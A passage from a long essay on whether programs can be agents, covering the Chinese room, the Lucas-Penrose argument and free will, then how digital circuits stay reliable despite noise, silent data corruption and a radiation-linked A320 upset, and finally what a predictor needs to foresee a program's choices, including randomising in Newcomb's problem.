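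Most critics dispute the claim that nothing in the room understands. According to the *systems reply*, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. If someone objects that he now contains a second system that does understand, Searle replies that this system knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", not that the story is about hamburgers.

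Searle's answer relies on the doubtful principle that if a person does not understand something, no part of that person does. Suppose he memorises a chess program written in meaningless symbols and carries it out without knowing that it has anything to do with chess. He might beat a grandmaster and sincerely deny that he can play. Something in this situation plays chess well, and Searle's own report is poor evidence of what it is. Understanding may be different from playing chess, but we need a reason to think so, and the person's ignorance alone is not enough.

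According to the *robot reply*, the room understands nothing because it is isolated from the world. If the program controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be connected to actual hamburgers. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend Searle's answer that the camera only supplies more symbols. The person inside the robot would still match them by shape, without knowing that some came from a camera and that others moved an arm. Searle adds that anyone who gives the robot reply has conceded that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols.

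Bishop and Nasuto support Searle with a recent argument by Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages and then into numbers, a program processes the numbers, and motors turn the results back into movement. The program deals only with numbers, so Lerchner considers it as cut off from the world as the person in the room. But a similar description fits a brain, which receives only nerve impulses. Searle and his defenders must explain what the brain does with its impulses that a computer could not do with its numbers. Searle leaves the details to science, while Bishop and Nasuto look for the answer in metabolism, which brings them close to Jaeger's view.

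### The Lucas-Penrose argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people can see mathematical truths that no computer could prove. His argument uses *formal systems*, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them. A computer that prints theorems of arithmetic is in effect following the rules of such a system.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. For any such system *S*, he showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*S* cannot prove this statement". If *S* proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts *G*. A consistent *S* therefore cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

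Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, we can set out Lucas's argument in four steps:

1. If a person's mathematical reasoning is a program, then the statements that the person can prove are the theorems of some formal system *S*.
2. If *S* is consistent, it cannot prove its own statement *G*.
3. The person can see that *G* is true.
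4. Therefore the person's reasoning is not *S*, and the same argument works for any other system.

Adding *G* to the computer's axioms does not help, because the resulting system has a new unprovable statement. Lucas thought he could answer every proposed program this way until his opponents gave up.

The weak point is the claim that the person can see that *G* is true. Gödel's proof shows only that *G* is true *if S is consistent*, and a computer running *S* can prove that conditional statement too. To go beyond what the computer can prove, the person must know that *S*, which is supposed to be their own reasoning, is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs. Lucas therefore needs some independent reason to think that we can know our own reasoning is consistent.

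Lucas gave several reasons to think that human minds are consistent. People make mistakes, but they drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both halves. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so such a machine could prove any statement, and people don't believe just anything. Lucas also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all.

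None of this is enough, because someone could hold contradictory beliefs for a lifetime without noticing, or reason by a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. We may also have to assume something false. praatika (2006) remarked in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that even eminent logicians have believed inconsistent theories. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published such a theory and learned of the contradiction in a letter from Bertrand Russell.

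Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that constructing *G* requires a thorough grasp of *S*, and that the system behind human reasoning may be too complicated for any human to grasp. If so, we could be consistent programs that are unable to work out which statement we cannot prove. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find it.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave a new version in 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes the new version. Suppose a system *F* captures everything I can know by reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion. So *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that I am *F*. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of *F*′ is true. But *F*′ cannot prove it, which contradicts the supposition that *F* captures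 my reasoning. Penrose concluded that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, and that explaining it may require a revolution in physics. His argument still relies on knowing that one's own reasoning is sound, which requires even more than knowing that it is consistent.

### Undetermined choice

Libertarians about free will, who have no connection with the political movement, believe that people sometimes choose freely and that they could not do so if earlier events settled every choice. This suggests another argument against programs:

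1. An agent chooses freely, which means that it could have chosen differently even with exactly the same past and the same laws of nature.
2. A program is deterministic unless it includes a random element.
3. A random element does not give a program control over its choices.
4. Therefore no program is an agent.

The usual defence of the first premise is Peter van Inwagen's *consequence argument*. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born. We have no control over either, so we have no control over what follows from them.

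Compatibilists believe that freedom and determinism can both exist. Many say that a person could have chosen differently if wanting to, or seeing better reasons to, would have led her to do so. A prisoner in a locked cell fails this test because he would stay inside whatever he wanted. Someone who stays at home to finish a book passes it, even if a perfect physicist could have predicted her choice. Harry Frankfurt went further and denied that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In a typical version of his example, a neurosurgeon is ready to step in if Jones is about to change his mind, but Jones goes ahead for his own reasons and the surgeon does nothing. Jones seems responsible for what he did, although he could not have done anything else.

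By the compatibilist standard, a chess program could have castled if it would have castled after finding that doing so led to a better position. Determinism alone therefore doesn't rule out that the program is free, though it may still lack freedom in some sense that matters.

Libertarians' opponents can also turn the point about randomness against them. Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, imagined that Alice decides whether to lie and that God then returns the universe a thousand times to the moment before her decision. If her choice is undetermined, she will lie in some replays, say about half, and tell the truth in the others. Everything about Alice before the decision is the same each time, including her character and her reasons. So it seems to be chance that she lied in one replay and not in the next, and chance doesn't give her control over what she does.

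Robert Kane tried to solve this problem with the case of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants to help and to go on, and is trying to do both. Even if it is undetermined which effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. This explains how an undetermined choice can be deliberate, but it does not clearly explain why she controls which effort succeeds. Other libertarians say that the agent herself, and not only the events in her brain, settles which choice she makes, but they have found it hard to explain what this means.

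Some writers have looked for a place in the brain where an undetermined choice could occur. The proposals that Bishop and Nasuto consider include one by the philosopher Karl Popper and the neuroscientist John Eccles, who located this place at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Finding indeterminacy there would show that the brain is not a deterministic machine, but it would not solve van Inwagen's problem about Alice.

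### Would the missing ingredient change what the agent does?

We can test all four arguments the same way, by asking whether some program without the supposed ingredient would make the same choices as an agent that has it, in every situation that could arise in the game. If so, the program can replace the agent without the other players seeing any difference in its moves.

The Chinese room passes because Searle stipulates that its answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He could also carry out the five-line program by hand, with its words in Chinese, and play the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that he was playing anything. The other player would get the same 0, 1, 3 or 5 points as if a computer had run the program. A simulated player that prints "defect" has defected, just as a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. Searle's comparison of a computer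 model of thinking to a model of a storm, which doesn't get anyone wet, therefore fits moves in a game less well.

Understanding might also matter to a player who cares about the other player's welfare. If the other player can't benefit from anything, the payoffs change, and the best move may change too, even though the other player behaves exactly as before.

Self-production by itself does not affect an agent's moves either. A cell and a perfect simulation of it differ in what they are made of and what keeps them going, but by hypothesis they behave identically. Rubin and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "non-computable". It can mean that no algorithm can generate a system's behaviour, that no finite set of axioms fully describes the system, or that a computational model predicts the system successfully without explaining its agency. Only the first implies that any program standing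 in for the system must sometimes choose differently from it. Rosen made a claim of this first kind. Much of what Jaeger and colleagues say is of the third kind, since they accept that algorithms can approximate living things and regard the failure to explain them as the deeper problem.

Rubin and colleagues give protein folding as an example of how living things go beyond computation. They argue that nobody can deduce a protein's final shape from its sequence and the physics of folding alone. AlphaFold, a program that predicts these shapes, was trained on a large database of experimentally measured shapes, and its predictions are still imperfect. This may be a fair point about explanation, but it is a weak one about prediction, because a predictor can use any evidence and need not be perfect. People also predict what their friends will do from past behaviour, not from physics.

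If Lucas is right, what a program lacks does change behaviour, because a person would assert some statement that the program never would. The difference might still have no effect on most games, since players do not have to judge Gödel statements in them. One could design a game where they do, by paying a player for correctly identifying such a statement as true.

Boyer remarked that everything a human being ever says or does is finite, so some program could produce exactly the same output, if only by listing it. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person *could* do, not what they turn out to have done. Boyer's program certainly exists, but it can't be used for prediction in practice, because nobody knows which program it is until the person has acted.

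Undetermined choice also affects behaviour, at least in single cases. If Alice's decision is undetermined, no deterministic program can be guaranteed to match it. A program with a source of random numbers could still lie as often as she does, and Jaeger's definition of an algorithm allows for random steps. If libertarian choices follow fixed odds, a predictor can know the odds and miss only the individual outcomes. If the agent overrides the odds, enough observations should reveal a pattern that the physics of the brain does not explain. Libertarians who want free will to make no detectable difference therefore have to accept that a program with random steps could stand in for a free person.

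### Two claims about agents and programs

One example would prove that an agent can be a program, but the stronger claim that every agent is a program would be false if even one agent were not.

Lucas's argument counts only against the stronger claim, that people are programs. If people can see truths that no program can prove, then people are not programs, but a chess program may still be an agent. Jaeger, Searle and the libertarians also challenge the weaker claim, that a program can be an agent, because each describes something that programs supposedly lack. Their arguments succeed only if "agent" means more than it does in game theory. A player in a game needs only to rank outcomes by number and follow a rule for choosing, and nobody in these disputes denies that a program can do both.

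Game theorists therefore need only the weaker claim to pose their problems. Danielson builds his players as programs, and the two copied AI systems in Carlsmith's example are programs too. The analysis of those cases is the same whether or not the players are alive, understand anything or have free will.

Applying the results to people requires a further assumption. The stronger claim would be enough, but so would the weaker assumption that, in the choices that matter, people behave as some program would and a predictor can find a good enough version of that program. Someone who has returned every lost wallet for thirty years will probably return the next one, whether or not her brain is a computer. The weaker assumption does not cover results that depend on players reading each other's exact code, because nobody can read a person that way and many different programs could make all the same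 choices she does.

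## Whether digital logic is reliable although it rests on quantum physics

A program's text fixes what every run should do, but a run is a physical process in which electrons, which obey quantum mechanics, move through a chip. On the standard interpretation, quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for some events, such as when a radioactive nucleus decays. If chance governs the particles, two machines could run the same program on the same inputs and do different things. This worry was behind a reader's question to Carlsmith about his two copied AI systems.

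No physical computer is strictly deterministic, but computers come very close because engineers design them so that the behavior of individual electrons almost never affects the result.

### How a noisy voltage becomes a dependable bit

A digital circuit represents a bit, a 0 or a 1, as a voltage. With a 1-volt power supply, the designer might count an input below 0.3 volts as a 0 and an input above 0.7 volts as a 1, and decide that no signal should rest in between. Outputs must meet a stricter standard, say below 0.1 volts for a 0 and above 0.9 volts for a 1. A 0 that leaves one circuit below 0.1 volts can then pick up 0.2 volts of noise on its way to the next circuit and still count as a 0. Engineers call this allowance the *noise margin*.

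The margin would soon run out if noise accumulated. In a chain of 10,000 analogue amplifiers that each add a random error of about 1 millivolt, the errors add up to about 100 millivolts. *Logic gates*, the small circuits that combine bits, avoid this by bringing the voltage back close to 0 or 1 volt at every step. The simplest gate is the inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Its two transistors act as switches. A low input connects the output to the 1-volt supply, and a high input connects it to ground, at 0 volts. If the input is a poor 0 at 0.25 volts, the output might be 0.98 volts, and a second inverter would turn that back into a 0 at perhaps 0.01 volts.

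This works because an inverter's output barely changes when its input varies near either end of the range, but changes steeply when the input crosses the middle. Each gate therefore pushes signals out of the gap towards one end of the range.

Gates also take time to respond. When a circuit adds 1 to the binary number 0111, the carry has to travel through several positions, and the output may pass through 0110, 0100 and 0000 before it settles at 1000. Storage cells copy their inputs only when a clock ticks, perhaps three billion times a second. The designer makes the interval between ticks longer than a signal takes to travel the slowest path through the gates, so the signals have settled by the time the cells copy them. A program's steps correspond to the values at the ticks, so the voltages in between don't affect the program.

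A common type of memory cell stores a bit with two inverters in a loop, each holding the other in place. In *Fundamental Thermal Limits on Data Retention in Low-Voltage CMOS Latches and SRAM*, Rezaei, Donato and colleagues (2020) simulated such a cell under conditions chosen to make it fragile. It ran on only 180 millivolts at 100°C, and its transistors were so small that one extra electron changed the voltage on one side of the loop by about 1.3 millivolts. The bit flips if noise brings the voltage difference between the two sides from 180 millivolts down past zero. After a month of continuous simulation, the difference had never fallen below 118 millivolts. As long as the difference is well above zero, the loop tends to restore it, which makes a flip exponentially unlikely. To see any flips, Rezaei and colleagues had to restart the simulation repeatedly from the rare moments when the cell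 had already drifted partway toward flipping.

### Thermal and quantum noise

Much of the noise in a chip is thermal. Electrons in any warm conductor move randomly, which makes the voltage fluctuate. This would happen even if electrons obeyed classical physics, so thermal noise does not depend on quantum chance.

Tunnelling is a quantum effect in which an electron gets through a thin insulating layer although it lacks the energy to get over it. So many electrons tunnel through a modern transistor that they form a fairly steady leakage current, which wastes power and heats the chip but rarely changes a bit by itself.

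Shot noise arises because a current consists of separate electrons that cross a barrier at random moments. People often class it as quantum noise, but it overlaps with thermal noise. Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues measured transistors running at very low voltage, where heat carries the electrons across the barrier (*Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, 2026). In that case, thermal noise is itself a form of shot noise. It accounted for about 70% of the fluctuations they recorded, and defects in the material that trap and release charge caused some of the rest.

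Quantum chance affects bits most directly through particles from outside the circuit. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging decay at unpredictable moments and emit particles, and cosmic rays produce showers of particles in the atmosphere. A single particle can release enough charge in the silicon to turn a 0 into a 1.

It makes little difference to a predictor which of these disturbances are truly undetermined and which are only too complicated to follow, because nobody can forecast the individual events in either case. What matters is how large the disturbances are compared with the noise margin. Freitas and colleagues give a formula for the thermal noise in a simple circuit with capacitance *C*, which measures how much charge the circuit stores per volt:

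variance of the voltage / (26 mV)² = 6 aF / *C*

Circuits made with the newest processes have capacitances of at least about 300 attofarads (an attofarad is 10^-18 farads), which gives a typical voltage fluctuation of about 4 millivolts. If such a circuit runs at 0.7 volts, a 0 and a 1 differ by about 1,300 electrons, and half the supply voltage is more than 90 times the typical fluctuation. The value of the bit doesn't depend on which electrons move or exactly when they do.

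Freitas and colleagues wanted noise because they were building chips that draw random samples. They found that ordinary passive circuits fluctuate too weakly to be useful, so they designed a circuit that amplifies the variance about ten times.

### The energy needed to avoid errors

Physicists measure thermal disturbances in units of *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, *kT* is about 4 × 10^-21 joules. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* puts the thermodynamic minimum energy for switching a bit at about 2 to 4 *kT*. Random thermal motion would often overwhelm a signal that small, making it useless for computing.

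Stein (1977), in *Noise-induced error rate as limiting factor for energy per operation*, calculated how much energy an idealised gate needs if thermal noise is to cause an error in no more than a fraction *A* of its operations:

*W* ≈ 3.9 *kT* ln(1/(5*A*))

The formula holds for error rates between 10^-7 and 10^-23. Solving it for *A* gives

*A* ≈ (1/5) e^(−*W*/(3.9 *kT*)),

so errors fall exponentially as the energy rises. Every additional 9 *kT* makes them ten times rarer.

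| Error rate *A* | Minimum energy |
|---|---|
| 10^-10 | about 84 *kT* |
| 10^-15 | about 128 *kT* |
| 10^-20 | about 173 *kT* |

Doubling the energy from 84 to 168 *kT* therefore cuts the error rate by a factor of about two billion. This is the main reason computers can be so reliable at a reasonable cost.

Large chips need very low error rates. If a billion gates each switched three billion times a second, an error rate of 10^-20 would produce a wrong bit about every 33 seconds, while 10^-25 would produce one about every 39 days. *Computation using Noise-based Logic* (Kish, Khatri and Horvath, 2010) gives 70 to 80 *kT* as the minimum energy for an error rate of about 10^-25, whereas Stein's formula, applied slightly beyond its range, gives about 218 *kT*. Such estimates depend on how one idealises the gate, but real circuits exceed both by a wide margin. The 300 aF circuit at 0.7 volts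 stores about 18,000 *kT*. Designers need much of that surplus because transistors differ slightly, neighbouring wires interfere and the supply voltage dips.

### Kish's forecast

The surplus shrinks as transistors get smaller. In *End of Moore's law* (2002), Laszlo Kish warned that thermal noise could abruptly end the exponential growth in memory size and clock speed "within 6-8 years, or earlier". Smaller transistors have less capacitance, which increases the noise voltage, and manufacturers were also lowering the supply voltage to limit heat, which reduced the noise margin. Transistors then measured about 100 nanometres. According to *Noise threatens Moore's Law* (Dumé, 2002), Kish expected the limit at around 40 nanometres and thought the only way to avoid false bit flips was to stop packing transistors more densely.

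Eight years later, Kish and colleagues wrote that the forecast had been too optimistic. Clock speeds had stalled at about 3 gigahertz in 2003, when transistors were at 90 nanometres. By 2010 transistors had shrunk to 45 nanometres, which should have allowed about 10 gigahertz, but clocks still ran only slightly above 3. The early cause was leakage from tunnelling, which heated the chips. Manufacturers could compensate by lowering the voltage, which would cause exponentially more errors, or by running the chips more slowly than the transistors allowed. They mostly chose the slower speeds.

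Kish correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop growing, but he was wrong that noise would stop miniaturisation. Manufacturers have since packed transistors far more densely than they did in 2010, although names such as "7 nanometres" no longer give the size of any particular part of a transistor. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015), which cites Kish's paper, put the limits of scaling 30 to 40 years away. A chip's error rate is also partly an engineering choice, since manufacturers gave up speed to keep chips reliable when physics made it hard to have both.

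### Processors that give wrong answers

The calculations so far assume that the chip has no defects, but some chips do. The most troublesome defective chips cause *silent data corruption*, in which a processor produces a wrong result without signaling an error.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million Alibaba Cloud processors in 28 data centres across 14 countries. Over 32 months they ran 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer, some of which repeated a single instruction in a loop while others imitated real applications. They found 3.61 faulty processors in every 10,000. About 90% of these were caught before they went into service. The rest had passed the earlier tests, and some had also passed several rounds of regular testing. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across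 chip designs, and newer designs were not consistently better.

The manufacturer confirmed every fault that Wang and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues warn that their tests can miss faults and raise false alarms, and they know of some faults that the tests missed. In one case, a storage application kept reporting that users' data did not match its *checksum*, a short number computed from the data to reveal changes. After weeks of work, engineers found that the data was fine and that one processor sometimes calculated the checksum wrongly.

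Meta reported in July 2025 that silent data corruption affects about one device in a thousand in its data centres, compared with about one in a million for bit flips like those cosmic rays cause. It attributes the silent errors largely to defects in the silicon, some of which appear only after months of use. By these figures, manufacturing defects and wear threaten a computer's reliability much more than quantum chance does.

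Dimitris Gizopoulos, writing for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, explains that "1 in 1000" is the share of chips with a defect that can corrupt a result, not the share of results that are wrong. How often a defective chip gives a wrong result depends on how often its programs use the defective part and whether the defect is active at that moment, which may depend on conditions such as temperature. Nobody knows the overall rate of wrong results, and errors that leave no trace are hard to measure. Gizopoulos considers the problem real but does not expect it to "break computing".

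The share does give a rough upper limit. If one processor in a thousand is faulty, a single run on a randomly chosen processor has at most a one in a thousand chance of giving a wrong answer because of such a defect, apart from faults the tests missed. The chance is probably far lower, because even a faulty processor does most of its work correctly. The limit does not apply to repeated runs on the same machine, since a faulty processor may go wrong many times. Wang and colleagues found that some faults are highly reproducible. A chip that always gets the same multiplication wrong is deterministic in that respect, and someone who knew about the defect could predict its answers, but they would not be the answers that the program prescribes.

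### The Airbus A320 action

Particle strikes matter more in aircraft, because there is less air above them to absorb the radiation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched down in smooth air and clear weather. This lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice by the French investigators BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025).

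The suspected source was one of the two computers that control the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up and down. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) reports that engineers examined these computers and found no damage. Airbus then tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, this ruled out every scenario except a bit flip caused by radiation. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, which European regulators required before their next flight with passengers.

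SIDC points out that no burst of solar protons was under way that day, and considers a cosmic ray a more plausible cause than the Sun. Usually, a proton from space hits an atom high in the atmosphere and knocks out a neutron. The neutron travels down through the air and the aircraft until it strikes a silicon nucleus in a chip, and the recoiling nucleus releases charge that changes a stored bit. Changing one bit can turn 46 into 62, or 0 into 256.

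The official investigation has not confirmed this explanation. The safety board released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The board names the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It had not released its final report by August 2026, and on 20 October 2026 Airways Magazine's *How Solar Storms and Cosmic Radiation Impact Aircraft Maintenance Operations* still reported only Airbus's finding. The bit flip is therefore inferred from the failure of other explanations. The 2008 dive of a Qantas Airbus A330 is a reason for caution, because Australian investigators judged a particle strike extremely unlikely and traced the dive to false sensor data and a flaw in how the software handled it.

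To fix the A320, airlines mostly went back to an earlier version of the software. There is no final report, but in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the safety engineer Daniels (2026) infers from this remedy that bit flips are fairly common in aircraft and that most flight software tolerates them. Daniels guesses that the newer version added a function whose results the other computer did not check. If so, the particle was only part of the cause, and a program written to expect such errors would have kept the aircraft level.

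### Error-correcting memory

The simplest protection for stored data is a *parity bit*, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position. Error-correcting memory uses several parity bits, each checking a different group of positions, so the combination of failed checks identifies the flipped bit.

A small version, the Hamming code, protects four bits with three parity bits. The parity bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word, and the data occupies positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. The data 1011 becomes the word 0110011, in which every check covers an even number of 1s. If a particle flips the bit at position 6, the word becomes 0110001. Check 1 still passes, but checks 2 and 4 fail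 because each now covers an odd number of 1s. Adding the labels of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position to correct.

If two bits flip, this code changes the wrong bit. Practical memories usually add another parity bit, which lets them detect two errors, though they can still correct only one. As Daniels notes, error-correcting memory also does not protect data inside the processor, such as the numbers in its registers. It doesn't catch wrong calculations either. If a processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with valid parity bits.

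### Voting among unreliable parts

To catch wrong calculations, one can do them more than once. In three-way voting, three processors perform the same calculation and a voter passes on the majority's answer. Suppose each processor errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the answer is a single bit. The majority is wrong if exactly two processors err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. The total is

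3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 10^-6, voting reduces the error rate to about 3 × 10^-12. Voting leaves the error rate unchanged if *p* is one half and increases it if *p* is higher.

The improvement depends on the faults being independent. If a shared design flaw made all three processors wrong together once in 100 million calculations, the error rate would be about 10^-8, more than 3,000 times higher than the formula gives. In about half of the faulty processors that Wang and colleagues examined, the defect affected every core (a unit of the chip that can run a program on its own). Voting among cores of the same chip would therefore protect against fewer faults than the formula implies. Running three copies of a program also doesn't protect against a mistake in the program itself.

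The voter can fail too. If it reverses the correct output with probability *ε*, the error rate becomes

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

A voter that errs once in a million calculations brings the system's error rate back to about 10^-6, which is no better than a single processor's. Engineers therefore make the voter much simpler and more reliable than the processors whose outputs it compares.

The mathematician John von Neumann asked in the 1950s whether a machine could be reliable if *all* its parts were unreliable, including the voters. In his design, each signal travels on several wires at once, and after each step a separate voter restores each wire from a sample of the others. A single voter is used only at the very end. If the formula is applied repeatedly with *ε* = 0.01, the error rate on each wire settles at about 1.03%, however many steps there are. Without voting, a signal with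 a 1% chance of flipping at each step would be wrong about 43% of the time after 100 steps. The method works in this simplified model as long as the voters err less than one time in six. Above that, the signal eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann used large bundles of wires and shuffled them between steps to keep their errors nearly independent.

Aircraft designers use simpler forms of the same idea. Daniels worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit flipped. When a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from the other two.

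### Carlsmith's calculators

Carlsmith's two calculators come from the same factory and add by the same method, so they very reliably pass through the same memory states. If quantum chance ever makes them show different answers, he counts that as a malfunction.

The physics supports his claim that good calculators agree. The gates remove nearly all the variation between runs at every step, so one can predict what a program will do without considering the electrons. Calling a disagreement a malfunction is also reasonable, since a calculator hit by a neutron fails by the same standard as a broken one. That standard does not cover a program that draws random numbers on purpose, because two copies of it can differ when nothing has gone wrong.

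But the definition doesn't specify how often malfunctions happen. If each run independently goes wrong once in a million times, the two runs will disagree at most about twice in a million. If someone picks two untested processors at random from a population like Alibaba's, the chance that at least one has a fault the tests would catch is about 7 in 10,000, and that fault may not affect the choice.

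For two copies of a program in a Prisoner's Dilemma, producing the same output matters more than producing the correct one. Two calculators with the same design flaw show the same wrong answer, so each one's answer still predicts the other's. A predictor who worked only from the program's text would be wrong about both.

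## What a predictor must know to reproduce a choice

Even if a machine never makes an error, someone who has the full text of its program may fail to predict what it will do. This player for a hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma depends on several other things:

```
1  read the other player's last move
2  add 1 to the stored count of rounds
3  draw a random whole number from 1 to 10
4  if the other player defected, print "defect"
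5  otherwise, if the count is 100, print "defect"
6  otherwise, if over 2 milliseconds have passed since line 1, print "defect"
7  otherwise, if the random number is 10, print "defect"
8  otherwise, print "cooperate"
```

Its output depends on the code, the inputs, the stored state (what the program remembers from earlier rounds), the timing and the random numbers. A predictor who has four of these can still go wrong without the fifth:

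| Missing | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Code | Someone who has only watched the program play cannot know about line 5, and will probably expect cooperation in round 100. |
| Inputs | Without the other player's last move, nobody can tell whether line 4 applies. |
| Stored state | A fresh copy of the program has a count of 1, so it may cooperate in round 100 when the original defects. |
| Timing | Another job on the machine delays the program by 3 milliseconds, and it defects. A copy on an idle machine cooperates. |
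| Random numbers | When everything else favours cooperation, the program still defects one time in ten. |

Not knowing the other player's moves could spoil a predictor's forecasts for every round, while not knowing the count spoils only one.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) say that anyone who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, no matter how the program works. This assumes the predictor also has the program's inputs and stored state, and enough time.

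An agent can base its choice on inputs that are hard for a predictor to get. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader suggested that a player in Newcomb's problem should base the choice on an astronomical observation made at the last moment. Light that arrives from a distant star after the prediction can carry information that nobody on Earth could have had earlier. Another reader suggested using a digit from an unknown mathematical result. A third, Pengvado, replied that this would not hide the digit from the predictor, which can do whatever calculation the player does.

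### Pseudo-random and quantum-random numbers

Most programs that draw random numbers actually calculate them. A simple generator starts from a number called the *seed*, then repeatedly multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. With the seed 7, the first five results are 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. These *pseudo-random* numbers look irregular, but anyone with the rule and the seed gets the same ones. Practical generators use much larger numbers, and a good one makes it very hard to work out the seed from the output. But the seed is part of the program's stored state. If line 3 used such a generator, a predictor with the seed could calculate in advance which rounds would draw a 10.

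A program can also take its random numbers from a quantum event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. A predictor can only give the probability of such an event. Experiments count against the idea that the atom has a hidden seed too. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) explains why, using a game for two cooperating players who cannot communicate.

Alice and Bob each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers match, unless both receive a 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. If they fix all their answers in advance, they can win at most 75% of the time. To win whenever at least one of them receives a 0, Alice's answer to 0 must match both of Bob's answers, and her answer to 1 must match his answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so they lose when both receive a 1. If they instead choose their answers by measuring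 a pair of *entangled* particles, whose properties are linked by quantum mechanics, they can win about 85% of the time.

Experiments since the 1980s have confirmed such results more and more firmly. The particles can't have carried fixed outcomes for every possible measurement, unless they influence each other faster than light or some conspiracy links them to the measuring equipment. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft defends a version of the conspiracy, but Aaronson considers indeterminism about as well established as evolution. David Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics makes the same predictions as the standard theory, so it gives a predictor no advantage.

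### Quantum dice in Newcomb's problem

*Cheating Omega*, a post on LessWrong, uses quantum randomness to try to beat the predictor in Newcomb's problem, called Omega. The player commits to flipping two quantum coins, taking both boxes if both land tails and otherwise taking only the opaque box. Omega cannot foresee how the coins will land. Since the player will take one box with probability 75%, Omega's best guess is one box, and it puts in the million. The player's expected payoff is

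0.75 × $1,000,000 + 0.25 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,250,

which is $250 more than a player gets by always taking one box. If *p* is the probability of taking only the opaque box, the payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − *p*) for any *p* above one half. The gain can therefore approach $500 but never reach it.

Flipping two coins still gains $250 over always taking one box when the predictor is imperfect. If Omega reverses its prediction at random 1% of the time, always taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, flipping two coins $990,250, and always taking both boxes $11,000.

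According to the post, both outcomes of a quantum coin flip happen, in different branches of the universe, but the argument needs only a coin that Omega cannot predict. A pseudo-random coin is not good enough, because if Omega has the seed, it leaves the box empty exactly when the player takes both boxes, and the expected payoff falls to $750,250.

Omega can also respond to a quantum coin without foreseeing how it lands. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a 2006 blog post, points out that a predictor who knows *p* can fill the box with the same probability. The expected payoff is then

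$1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1. Nozick's original paper has a harsher rule in a footnote, under which the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to randomise. The three rules give very different results:

| Rule for filling the opaque box | Payoff with two quantum coins | Best value of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it if one box is the likelier choice | $1,000,250 | Just over 0.5 |
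| Fill it with probability *p* | $750,250 | 1 |
| Leave it empty if the player randomises | $250 | 1 |

So the trick works only against a predictor that treats a 75% chance of taking one box as a simple yes, and even then it adds less than 0.05% to the player's winnings. When readers of *Cheating Omega* proposed other rules, the author replied that they were changing the game. One reader suggested that Omega could require a probability above 99.95%, which would limit the gain to 50 cents.

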